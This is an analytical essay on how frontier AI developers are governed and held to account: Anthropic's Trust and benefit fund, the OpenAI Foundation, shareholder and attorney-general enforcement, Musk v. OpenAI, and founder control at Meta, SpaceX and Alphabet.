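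The bottom row of the table shows that if Anthropic grew tenfold, fixed steps would let the board give the fund 41% of the company. It is hard to believe that Anthropic's lawyers intended that. They may have relied on the board's discretion to prevent it, or they may have meant the steps to compound. Until Anthropic publishes a second threshold, 13% is the more natural reading, but 9% remains possible.

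At $249 a share and with the current number of shares, Anthropic would be worth about $4.5 trillion. A 9% stake would then be worth about $405 billion and a 13% stake about $585 billion, a difference of about $180 billion. The board could also add nothing and leave the fund with its original stake.

The board can grant or refuse the fund further shares, which gives it influence over the fund's managers. At $249 a share, each further 2% would be worth about $90 billion, more than the whole fund was worth at the offering price. Managers who wanted that money would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the directors.

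The rule also makes the fund's value unusually sensitive to the share price. If the price tripled, an ordinary shareholder's stake would triple in value, but the fund's would be worth 5.4 times as much if it held 9% by then, and 7.8 times as much if it held 13%. Anthropic presents this as a benefit, because the public's share increases as the company grows. It would also tempt a manager who had to comment on a risky but profitable release to support it.

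### Pledges that individuals control

Anthropic estimates that about a fifth of its shares will go to public purposes. That includes the fund's shares and separate pledges by the founders and employees. The people who run the fund don't decide where the pledged money goes.

| Shares set aside | Approximate value | Who decides how to spend them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion at $83 a share | The fund's managers |
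| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion at $83 a share | Each founder |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion on TechCrunch's estimate | Each employee |
| Anthropic's match of employees' pledges | $53 billion on TechCrunch's estimate | Follows the employees' choices |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $130 billion in October 2025 | The Foundation's board |

The founders' pledge is "voluntary" and "revocable", as Canelakes (2026) puts it in the headline of *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Anthropic has made a firmer promise to its staff. It agreed to add three shares for each one that longer-serving employees give and one for each that newer employees give, and it has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to WFTV.

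Thousands of separate donors are harder for a company to direct than one fund, but these donors have much in common. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Wolfolds warns that nonprofits tend to adapt their programmes to "where the money is". This could also affect oversight, because groups that test or criticise AI models will have a reason to hope Anthropic's share price stays high if they come to rely on gifts of its stock, even if no donor asks for a favour.

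### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

Faisal reports that Anthropic describes its fund as roughly analogous to OpenAI's foundation. Both hold shares for public purposes, but Anthropic's board controls its fund unless the operating agreement provides otherwise, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's board appoints the directors of OpenAI Group. The Foundation's board also manages its stake and decides how to spend the proceeds.

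The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the October 2025 restructuring, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment, according to The New Indian Express. Bret Taylor announced at the time that the Foundation would start by committing $25 billion, about 19% of the stake's value, to health and "AI resilience", which means helping society withstand the risks of AI.

Spending began much more slowly. In March 2026, the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. That minimum is less than 1% of the stake's value at the restructuring. A slow start can be sensible, since a new grantmaker needs time to hire staff and find good projects. But nearly all of the Foundation's wealth meanwhile stays in OpenAI shares, and it will probably have to sell some of them to pay the full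 $25 billion.

This creates a conflict when safety is expensive. Suppose the Foundation's directors must decide whether to support a six-month delay to a new model, and they expect the delay to cut OpenAI's value by 10%. Based on the October 2025 figures, the Foundation would lose $13 billion, which is equal to more than half of its $25 billion commitment. The directors might already have promised some of that money to hospitals and research laboratories.

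OpenAI requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but this solves only part of the problem. The rule should stop directors from weighing the Foundation's interest as a shareholder, but a director could argue that paying for cures also serves the mission. The $13 billion would then count as a loss to the mission instead of a loss to a shareholder. The best reply is that the rule would mean very little if directors could avoid it by promising to spend the profits well.

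Directors who cared only about the share price would still want to prevent disasters that people would trace back to OpenAI, because such a disaster could cost the Foundation far more than a delay would. The conflict between the share price and safety is worse for harms that appear slowly, fall on people outside the company or are hard to attribute to one developer.

The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares and investing the money elsewhere. A fund with a tenth of its wealth in OpenAI would lose only 1% if the company's value fell by 10%. But the Foundation would also give up votes that help it block the removal of directors, and miss later gains if OpenAI kept growing.

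In an April 2026 policy paper described by EconoTimes, OpenAI proposed a more diversified national fund, called the Public Wealth Fund. It would invest in a range of long-term assets and so benefit from growth in both AI companies and the businesses that use AI. The fund could distribute its returns to citizens, including those who own no investments. It would depend much less on any single company's safety decisions, but OpenAI left open how to pay for it.

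Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's plan by recommending that it give the shares "directly to the public", which would remove the need for managers. If Anthropic divided the first 5% equally among everyone in the United States, each person would get about two and a half shares, worth around $200 at the offering price. This would prevent anyone from steering the money towards favoured causes, but it would also rule out using it to pay for a vaccine programme or to help the workers who had lost most.

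### What public pension funds show about mixed boards

Public pension funds have long drawn their board members from several sources. CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees, has 13 board members. Employees and retirees elect six, the governor and leaders of the legislature appoint three, and four serve because they hold another office, such as state treasurer. A majority takes seven votes, so even if the six elected members vote together, they need at least one other member's support.

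*Political Representation and Governance* (2018), a *Journal of Finance* paper by Aleksandar Andonov, Yael Hochberg and Joshua Rauh, compares the make-up of US public pension fund boards with the returns on their private equity investments, which are stakes in companies that mostly do not trade on a stock exchange. It classifies trustees by whom they represent (the state, the plan's members or the general public) and by how they got their seats (by appointment, by election or by holding another office). Returns differ widely between private equity funds, so a board's choices can make a large difference.

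In one study, pension funds with more state officials on their boards earned lower returns, even though those officials had relatively strong financial education and experience. The lower returns seemed to come partly from politically convenient investments, and were worse where the finance industry had made larger political contributions. Funds whose boards were dominated by elected plan members also did worse than others, but by less, which the study attributes to those members' limited financial experience.

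States differ in many ways besides their pension boards, so the study cannot prove that the trustees caused all of the difference. But laws passed decades earlier often set who sat on these boards, so poor returns probably did not lead states to choose those boards.

The results do not predict how well Anthropic's fund or the OpenAI Foundation will invest. Both start with a huge holding in one company, while pension funds choose among hundreds of private equity funds. A pension fund also has a clear test of success, because it owes its members specific payments. Success is harder to judge for a fund for "the public benefit", which can earn excellent returns and still spend the money badly.

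The evidence on state officials is more relevant, because their expertise did not make up for the political pressures on them. Even first-rate investors and grantmakers could face a similar problem at Anthropic's fund if they needed the company's approval to keep their posts or to receive the next 2% of its shares. Inexperience is easier to fix than a manager's fear of displeasing the people who appointed them, which training would not remove. If workers who had lost their jobs to AI elected some of the managers, the fund could pay for training and independent advisers.

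## Who can hold directors and trustees to account

Directors and trustees who make a bad decision can lose their posts, face a lawsuit or have to explain themselves in public. At Anthropic and OpenAI, different people can impose each of these consequences, and someone harmed by a model can impose almost none of them.

### Appointers and fellow directors

Removal is the quickest sanction. The Trust can remove the directors it elects at Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation can replace any director of OpenAI Group. Neither has to prove wrongdoing or go to court. Directors have left both companies, but neither the Trust nor the Foundation has announced removing one.

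In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", even after it had elected most of the board, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. However, the directors it elects could vote to dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could still imagine a crisis like Altman's dismissal at Anthropic.

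Directors usually cannot remove one another, though the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could in 2023. Directors can demand the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to their work, and ask a court to order access if the executives refuse. They can also vote against a decision and have their dissent recorded in the minutes.

Anthropic's directors can protest more effectively by resigning now that the company is listed. If a director of a listed US company resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, securities rules require the company to describe the disagreement publicly within four business days. Jay Kreps left in May 2026, before those rules applied to Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell from his departure whether there was a disagreement.

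### What shareholders can sue over

The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says public shareholders could do "nothing" if Anthropic's managers prove unequal to the job, which is close to the truth on voting. It reports that the founders keep 50.1% of the vote until about three years after the number of co-founders at the company falls below three. Earlier reports said, less precisely, that this control ends once "most" of them have gone.

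But shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty. Section 367 of Delaware's company law, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 367. Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a)*, requires them to own at least 2% of the company's shares when the suit begins. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the minimum.

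For a company worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion. The $2 million alternative is 10,000 times smaller:

$2 million / $1 trillion = 0.000002 = 0.0002%, or one part in 500,000.

A shareholder would need 24,097 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83, or 20,583 at the first-day close of $97.17, which Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) reports. A hundred people each holding $20,000 in shares could bring the case together. If a disaster cut the price to $41.50, half the offering price, the same group would need 48,193 shares and might no longer qualify.

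OpenAI Group is not listed, so only the 2% test applies. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives a valuation of $852 billion, 2% of which is about $17 billion. Microsoft and the Foundation could sue, and perhaps so could a few large investors or a very well-organised group of employees. A stock market listing would immediately lower the threshold to $2 million, which may be the most useful thing it would do for accountability at OpenAI.

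According to Open Casebook, ordinary Delaware companies have no such minimum for derivative suits, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company, not the shareholder. The older text of Section 367, in Justia's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), restricted only derivative suits. The current version covers any action to enforce the balancing duty, so a small shareholder cannot avoid the minimum by suing in their own name.

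The Trust itself appears to fail this test. It owns one of about 18 billion shares, far below 2%, and that share probably doesn't have a market value of $2 million, because it has no economic rights and cannot be sold. If Anthropic's directors ignored the public benefit, the Trust, which was created to protect that benefit, could replace the directors it elects. But it could not sue any director for failing to balance competing interests unless a large enough shareholder joined the suit.

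A user or bystander cannot sue under section 367 because they own no shares. Buying $2 million of stock after an accident would not help much, because a derivative plaintiff must normally have owned shares when the directors made the decision. A more basic obstacle is that, under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct.

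Injured people can still sue Anthropic for negligence or for selling a defective product, as they could any company. But these are claims for compensation, and the court would not decide whether the directors had weighed the public benefit properly.

The shareholders who can sue may not want more caution. The balancing duty includes their own financial interests, so a hedge fund could use section 367 to argue that the board had been too careful with a profitable model. It would probably lose because the legal test is lenient toward directors, but a shareholder who thought the board reckless would face the same test. Even a successful plaintiff might not recover money from the directors personally. Section 365(c) generally treats a failure to balance as neither bad faith nor disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest, and Delaware charters commonly protect directors from damages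 for mere carelessness.

No court has yet applied the duty to a decision about an AI model. The first Delaware ruling on PBC directors' duties came in July 2026 and concerned the sale of a company. The publicly traded PBCs that Boston 25 News names, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the software company Veeva Systems, are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Enforcing a trust that has no beneficiaries

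Only Anthropic and its large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the Trust in court. The designers' article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance does not specify how large a stake stockholders need or how long they must have held it. Whoever sues has to show that the trustees broke the Trust's terms, so disliking a lawful choice of director is not sufficient grounds.

Suppose the trustees leave a board seat empty for a year because they have not seriously looked for anyone. This could well breach their duty, but it is hard to find someone who would sue. Anthropic could, but its board would have to decide to. The directors on the founders' side have more influence while the seat is empty, and the directors the Trust elected would have to vote to sue the trustees who put them there. Large investors might be happy with a passive Trust. The people who might suffer from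 weak oversight have no right to bring the case.

An active trustee is at greater risk of being sued. If the trustees replaced several directors to stop a release and the share price fell by a fifth, wealthy investors would have a motive to sue and, if they had owned enough stock for long enough, the right to do so. The trustees would probably have a good defence, since protecting the public benefit is their job, but a trustee who wanted to avoid lawsuits would still do very little.

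In practice, the other trustees are most likely to deal with an idle colleague. They can decline to re-elect that person when the one-year term ends. But this check is unreliable if all the trustees are idle, and outsiders might not find out. No lawsuit to enforce the Trust has become public.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

Because OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can investigate whether the foundation's directors are serving its mission. State attorneys general supervise charities because the public, which is supposed to benefit from a charity's assets, cannot easily protect those assets. Anthropic has no equivalent public enforcer.

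Neither official can simply order OpenAI to keep its 2025 commitments. Enforcement would start with information, such as the 21 days' notice the Foundation must give California before certain major changes. The attorney general could then demand documents, negotiate and, if that failed, sue. The case could rest on the commitments or on the older rule that a charity's directors must use its assets for its purpose. A judge could block a transaction, order the Foundation to recover assets or, in a serious case, remove its directors.

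This power also extends indirectly to the company. If the company broke a promise about safety, an attorney general could argue that the Foundation's directors were failing in their duty by leaving the people responsible in office. If that argument succeeded, the Foundation might have to use its appointment power to replace them. No court has ruled on this argument.

Neither attorney general has announced a lawsuit over the commitments. So far they have exerted influence through negotiation, in which they helped persuade OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. But attorneys general sometimes go to court over a charity's shares, as Pennsylvania's did in 2002 when the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company.

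A member of the public can complain to an attorney general but cannot force the office to act. Both attorneys general are elected and have many other duties, and either state might hesitate to fight a company with OpenAI's resources and local importance. If California's attorney general declines to act, private people can apply for permission to bring a charity case in the public's name, but the attorney general also decides whether to grant it.

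None of this covers Anthropic's board, because no charity controls the company. Attorneys general can still enforce consumer protection and other general laws against it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to do in court what the attorneys general had chosen not to do. He had co-founded OpenAI, given it $38 million and left its board in 2018, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). In 2024, he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, arguing that they had taken a charity and used it to enrich themselves and outside investors. He later added Microsoft as a defendant.

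Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of breach of charitable trust, which means misusing assets given for a charitable purpose, and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping benefits they should not have had. In a third claim, he accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. The Free Press Journal reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal from the leadership and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

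The case went to trial in a federal court in Oakland in spring 2026, and much of it concerned whether Musk had sued in time. The law allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and OpenAI argued that both periods had expired. Musk answered that he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so involved in its early history should have known much sooner.

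On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late. The cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, according to International Business Times. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed all the claims.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. (His company xAI has a separate appeal there over data centre trade secrets, and news reports can confuse the two.) He called the loss a technicality, while OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Savitt had a point about motive, since Musk runs a rival AI company, but Musk could still be right that there was a breach, which the jury did not decide.

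The outcome therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's change of course was lawful. It does show that it is hard for a private person to challenge a nonprofit that changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and restructured six years later. Anyone who sued when the subsidiary was created would have had little evidence of harm, but waiting for that evidence risked missing the deadline to sue. California's attorney general has longer, generally ten years for a charity case, which is a good reason not to leave these cases to donors.

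Musk's suit also produced information that no shareholder or regulator had obtained, such as testimony from Zico Kolter about delayed models and from Mira Murati about the safety review. Musk lost, but the public learned more from the suit about how OpenAI's directors and executives behave than from anything the company had published voluntarily.

### Regulators and public disclosure

Securities regulators enforce rules on what a company tells investors, but they do not decide whether its models are safe. Anthropic had to print on the cover of its prospectus that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had neither approved the shares nor judged the document's accuracy.

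The SEC can get a lot of information out of a company before a listing, because its staff comment on drafts and ask for changes. *The LLM Public Offering* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2026) argues that existing rules already require much of what AI companies should disclose, and that the SEC should use those comments to settle which facts about AI matter to investors. A failed safety test might be one, and if the SEC agreed, executives would have to consider disclosure whenever a test went badly.

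Investors can also enforce these rules. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus, however few shares they own. Directors may have to pay personally unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. So a shareholder with ten shares could sue if the prospectus made a materially false statement about a safety test, but would need about 24,000 shares to argue that the board should have taken the test more seriously. The trustees are not directors and section 11 does not name them, although a plaintiff might argue that the Trust controls Anthropic and should share liability.

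Anthropic's warnings will make such suits difficult. The Los Angeles Times found that the prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times. But the prospectus also states that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", so an investor can hardly claim that the company promised success.

Other regulators can punish broken promises to users. According to the same column, the Federal Trade Commission accused Google in 2011 of deceiving people about their privacy, and later obtained a $22.5 million penalty over similar conduct, which was a record at the time but trivial for Google. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times. In both cases the company paid, so the cost fell on shareholders, including any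 who had objected.

The public has weaker rights to information than investors do. A Delaware PBC must report regularly on its public benefit, but only to its stockholders. The Delaware Code lets the company's charter or bylaws require it to report more often, publish the statement, or use an outside standard or certification. Once a company has thousands of shareholders, the statement will probably become public anyway. Judging the statement is harder than obtaining it, because the company writes its own assessment and there is no agreed measure of whether an AI company has benefited humanity.

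### A release that goes wrong

Suppose all seven seats on Anthropic's board are full. Staff find that a new model can sometimes disable the safety controls in industrial software. Managers report that new filters block nearly all requests to do this. The board's safety and risk committee questions the managers and supports the release. The full board then approves it by six votes to one, with all four directors chosen by the Trust in favour. Two months later, criminals get past the filters and use the model to shut down several water treatment plants, and people die.

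The victims' families would sue Anthropic. They would have to show that the company had been careless and that this helped cause the deaths, even though criminals carried out the attack. If the families won, the company would pay the damages.

Individuals are harder to hold responsible. Officers are the easiest to connect to the decision, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally sign it. If they had seen a test in which the filters failed and left it out of their report, they would have breached their duties to the company, and the board could dismiss or sue them. If they had made an honest mistake, the worst consequence would probably be dismissal.

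The directors could rely in good faith on what the officers told them, and a decision made after a detailed report and a discussion would easily pass the balancing test. Shareholders would have a better chance if they accused the directors of failing to oversee the company at all. Delaware judges allow such claims if directors set up no system for monitoring a critical risk, or knew of serious warnings and ignored them. In 2019, the state's supreme court let a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, because its board had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

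Section 367's minimum shareholding probably would not apply to this kind of claim, since the claim does not ask a court to enforce the balancing duty. But Anthropic has a committee for safety and risk, and in this example the committee did its job, so plaintiffs would need evidence that directors had ignored a clear warning, such as a memo from the staff who tested the filters.

The trustees would be even harder to hold to account than the directors. They did not vote on the release and could not lawfully have told the directors they appointed how to vote. Someone might argue that the trustees chose unqualified directors or ignored evidence the company shared with them, but only Anthropic or long-standing stockholders could bring that claim. Only three companies have ever given guardians of their mission the power to override investors, according to a Fortune (2026) article about a paper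 by the Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter. Courts have had very little chance to decide how far such guardians are responsible for the people they appoint.

| Group | Part in the release | Whom it could blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers | Tested the model, wrote the report and proposed the release | The board, whose independent majority approved it |
| Directors elected by the Trust | Supplied four of the six votes in favour | The officers, for the report they relied on |
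| Directors elected in the general vote | Supplied the other two votes in favour | The Trust's directors, who could have stopped the release |
| Trustees | Elected four directors | Those directors, who had to use their own judgement |
| Founder LLC | Elected three directors | The Trust, which had the board majority |

Some of this would happen at any company, since officers point to the board's approval and boards point to the officers' advice. The last three rows result from divided appointment, because no single appointer is responsible for the whole board.

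Those involved have much better excuses if a Trust seat is empty. Suppose the trustees proposed a safety expert for the seat, but the nominating committee refused consent, which HeadTopics reports it can do for one of the Trust's directors. A motion to stop the release then fails on a three-to-three tie, and the chief executive goes ahead. The trustees could blame the committee for the empty seat, and the committee could answer that the candidate was unsuitable. The three directors who voted to stop the release would have done all they could, and the other three could say they had only declined to interfere in an executive decision. The model would be on sale without a board vote in favour of releasing it, even though half the board considered it dangerous.

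OpenAI's directors would find it harder to shift blame between appointers, because the Foundation appoints the whole company board and nine people sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. If the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the model and not halted it, its members would have to explain why. An attorney general could also ask whether the directors had considered only the mission when deciding on safety, as the company's charter requires. Victims in Anthropic's case could not count on a public official to ask that question.

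### Do more appointers mean more watchers?

The case for dividing appointments is that people watch someone else's appointees more closely than their own. A director the founders did not choose can ask Dario Amodei an awkward question without risking the seat. The founders' directors have good reason to notice if a Trust director is lazy or unqualified. When one body appoints everyone, it may be reluctant to look for evidence that it chose badly.

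Delaware's rules on derivative suits give this argument some support. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must usually ask the board to pursue it before suing, unless at least half of the directors could not judge the request fairly. Suppose a shareholder accuses the three founder-side directors of hiding a danger. On a full board, the four Trust directors could still consider the claim, and they might decide that Anthropic should sue. If the founders had chosen the whole board, few directors would want to sue.

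The watchers have different interests, however, so they will notice different failures. Investors watch for lost money, while founders watch for threats to their control and, if they are sincere, to the mission. Only the trustees have the job of watching for harm to the public, and they have the least information about daily work. If a risky model was profitable and popular with staff, several watchers might see the same test results and be satisfied. HeadTopics reports that Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point.

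TheWrap noted in 2023 that directors owe duties to the company's shareholders but "won't easily forget those who nominated them". That loyalty can lead directors to defend their appointer's choices as well as question a rival's. If a board splits into two camps, they may become better at collecting evidence against each other than at judging an AI model.

A board probably gets more scrutiny when more parties appoint its directors, as long as somebody records who decided what. If the minutes show how each director voted on a release and what evidence each had seen, the trustees can tell whom to replace, and a director who dissented has a defence. A shareholder with credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing can ask to inspect those minutes without owning the $2 million of stock required to sue over the balancing duty. Neither company publishes its directors' votes on releases, and there may be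 no vote to record if officers release a model under standing authority.

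## AI companies whose boards answer to one controlling owner

At Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet, one or two founders have enough votes to choose every director. All three develop frontier AI. Meta makes the Muse models, SpaceX owns xAI, which makes Grok, and Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. None of them shares the power to appoint directors with a trust or a nonprofit, so their record gives some idea of how Anthropic and OpenAI might act if founders controlled their boards in the same way.

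### Who controls the votes

| Company | AI developer | Who controls the vote | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% |
| SpaceX | xAI | Elon Musk | 82.3% |
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Slightly more than half |

These founders keep control through dual-class stock. The public buys shares with one vote each or none, while the founders hold shares with ten. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of companies going public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies that listed this way have also beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those returns are a fair argument to investors for dual-class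 stock, but they aren't evidence of whether founders release models carefully.

A founder with ten-vote shares needs surprisingly few of them. Suppose the founder owns a fraction f of all the shares, and everyone else has one vote per share. The founder has a majority if

10f > 1 − f, so f > 1/11, or about 9.1%.

Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 342 million ten-vote shares and 2,196 million one-vote shares. The ten-vote shares are 13.5% of the total but carry 60.9% of the votes, and Zuckerberg holds nearly all of them. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, puts his voting power at "more than 61%".

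Meta's directors cannot safely defy Mark Zuckerberg, the company's controlling shareholder, even if they are independent of management. They serve one-year terms, so if a majority refused to release a model, he could replace them at the next annual meeting at the latest. Anthropic's founders cannot do that to the directors the Trust elects. On paper, Meta's board still looks more independent than Anthropic's. Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 11 of the company's 12 nominees as independent, and only independent directors sit on the committee that handles nominations, unlike at Anthropic.

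Meta's other shareholders have tried to change this. The May 2026 annual meeting voted on proposals to phase out the ten-vote shares and to publish voting results for each class separately. Separate results would have made it easier to see what ordinary shareholders wanted, as the proposal's supporters argue in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The board opposed both proposals, and shareholders rejected all the outside proposals, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026). Holders of about 92% of the voting power took part, so Zuckerberg had roughly two-thirds of the votes present, and the proposals could not have passed without his support.

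Musk's control of SpaceX is even tighter. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk would have 82.3% of the votes after the listing if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them. SpaceX (2026) announced when the sale closed that they had.

SpaceX's charter gives Musk a second protection. Holders of the ten-vote shares, called Class B, elect 51% of the directors on their own, rounded up to a whole number, which is five on a board of eight. They keep this right as long as any Class B shares exist. If only 1,000 remained, whoever held 501 of them would still choose most of the board. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as a director, chair or chief executive, and he owns more than 90% of the class, so in effect he can't be removed without his consent.

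The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large US pension funds, objected to SpaceX's governance plans before the company's listing. Its *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) asked SpaceX for one vote per share, or at least a time limit on the extra votes, for which it recommended seven years. The Council also objected to SpaceX's plan to use its status as a controlled company to avoid rules requiring a mostly independent board.

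SpaceX's shareholders would find it hard to sue over the reckless release of an AI model. The company is incorporated in Texas, and its bylaws require anyone suing on its behalf to hold at least 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the expected offering price of $135. A shareholder who met that threshold would also have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers, and carelessly releasing a dangerous model doesn't fall into any of these categories.

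Page and Brin together hold about 51% or 52% of the votes at Alphabet, according to its annual filings in recent years. Neither has a majority alone, so they control board elections only if they vote together. If they disagreed about a director, the other shareholders would decide. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright through Google, so DeepMind has no separate shareholders who could elect a board of its own.

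### Oversight bodies that did not last

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology, and Google agreed. But Google never published a list of the members, and outsiders could not tell what the board did. The New York Times later reported that the board had met at SpaceX's offices in 2015 and that Elon Musk took part. A few months after that meeting, he co-founded OpenAI, a competitor.

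DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They wanted a legal structure closer to a nonprofit's because they thought that a single company should not control very powerful AI. According to The Wall Street Journal, Google ended the talks in 2021, and senior Google executives were to make up most of the body that would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

DeepMind had little bargaining power after Google bought it. Google owned all the shares and funded its work, and in 2019 it wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The founders could have resigned, but the models and most of the researchers would have stayed with Google. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, in charge. He gained influence over far more of Google's research, but he reports to Google's chief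 executive.

A smaller panel at DeepMind did criticize the company publicly. From 2016, unpaid outside reviewers examined its health business, which worked with British hospitals, and published annual reports. The panel ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the business, a decision the reviewers had no power over.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult questions about AI. Thousands of employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Internal reviewers continued to handle these questions, and a group of senior executives decided the hardest cases.

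Google created the council only to give advice, so its failure is weak evidence about independent boards with real power. But it does show that who chooses the members matters a great deal. Google picked all eight itself, so staff who distrusted one appointment could complain only to Google.

Musk's xAI gave up a different kind of safeguard, its legal status as a public benefit corporation. Musk incorporated the company in Nevada with that status in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended the status by May 2024 without announcing it. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025 and is now part of SpaceX.

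The duty xAI had as a public benefit corporation was lenient and probably would not have made the company much more cautious. But Musk could drop it without any outside body's consent, whereas OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general when it restructured.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has operated since 2020 and can overrule Meta on whether particular posts stay on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Its members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, choose a small number of cases from users' appeals and questions that Meta sends them. Meta must carry out their decisions unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but can reject.

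Meta pays for its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trustees manage the money and formally appoint the board's members.

Meta chose the Oversight Board's first four co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other founding members. Under the board's charter, Meta also appoints the trustees, who appoint new members from candidates selected by a committee of the board. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not because Meta dislikes a decision.

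This makes the Oversight Board fairly independent once its members are in office, much like Anthropic's Trust. But Anthropic's Trust holds a share that elects directors, while Meta's trust holds money. Even a unanimous Oversight Board could not remove a Meta director or stop Meta from training a model.

Meta's Oversight Board has influenced how the company handles AI-generated posts. In February 2024, it called Meta's rule on manipulated media "incoherent" after reviewing an altered video of Joe Biden, and Meta announced broader labelling two months later. But the Oversight Board reviews what people post, not which models Meta releases. If Meta published a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the Oversight Board would have no case to review unless someone posted about it.

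Meta decides which content rules its Oversight Board applies. In January 2025, the company ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Oversight Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. The board could not restore the old rules, although it could rule on individual posts under the new ones.

Meta had good reasons to let someone else make a few of its decisions about individual posts, since these decisions bring it a lot of criticism and very little money. Giving someone else the right to stop a new model, however, could cost Meta billions of dollars.

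### Who approves a model at Google and Meta

Executives and staff approve frontier models at both companies. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability can go into general release only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. The framework names several such bodies, whose members all owe their positions to Google. According to Google DeepMind, its co-founder Shane Legg leads one of them, the AGI Safety Council.

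Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, a group of senior leaders decides whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. If they judge that the model could uniquely enable a catastrophe that Meta cannot prevent, they are to stop development.

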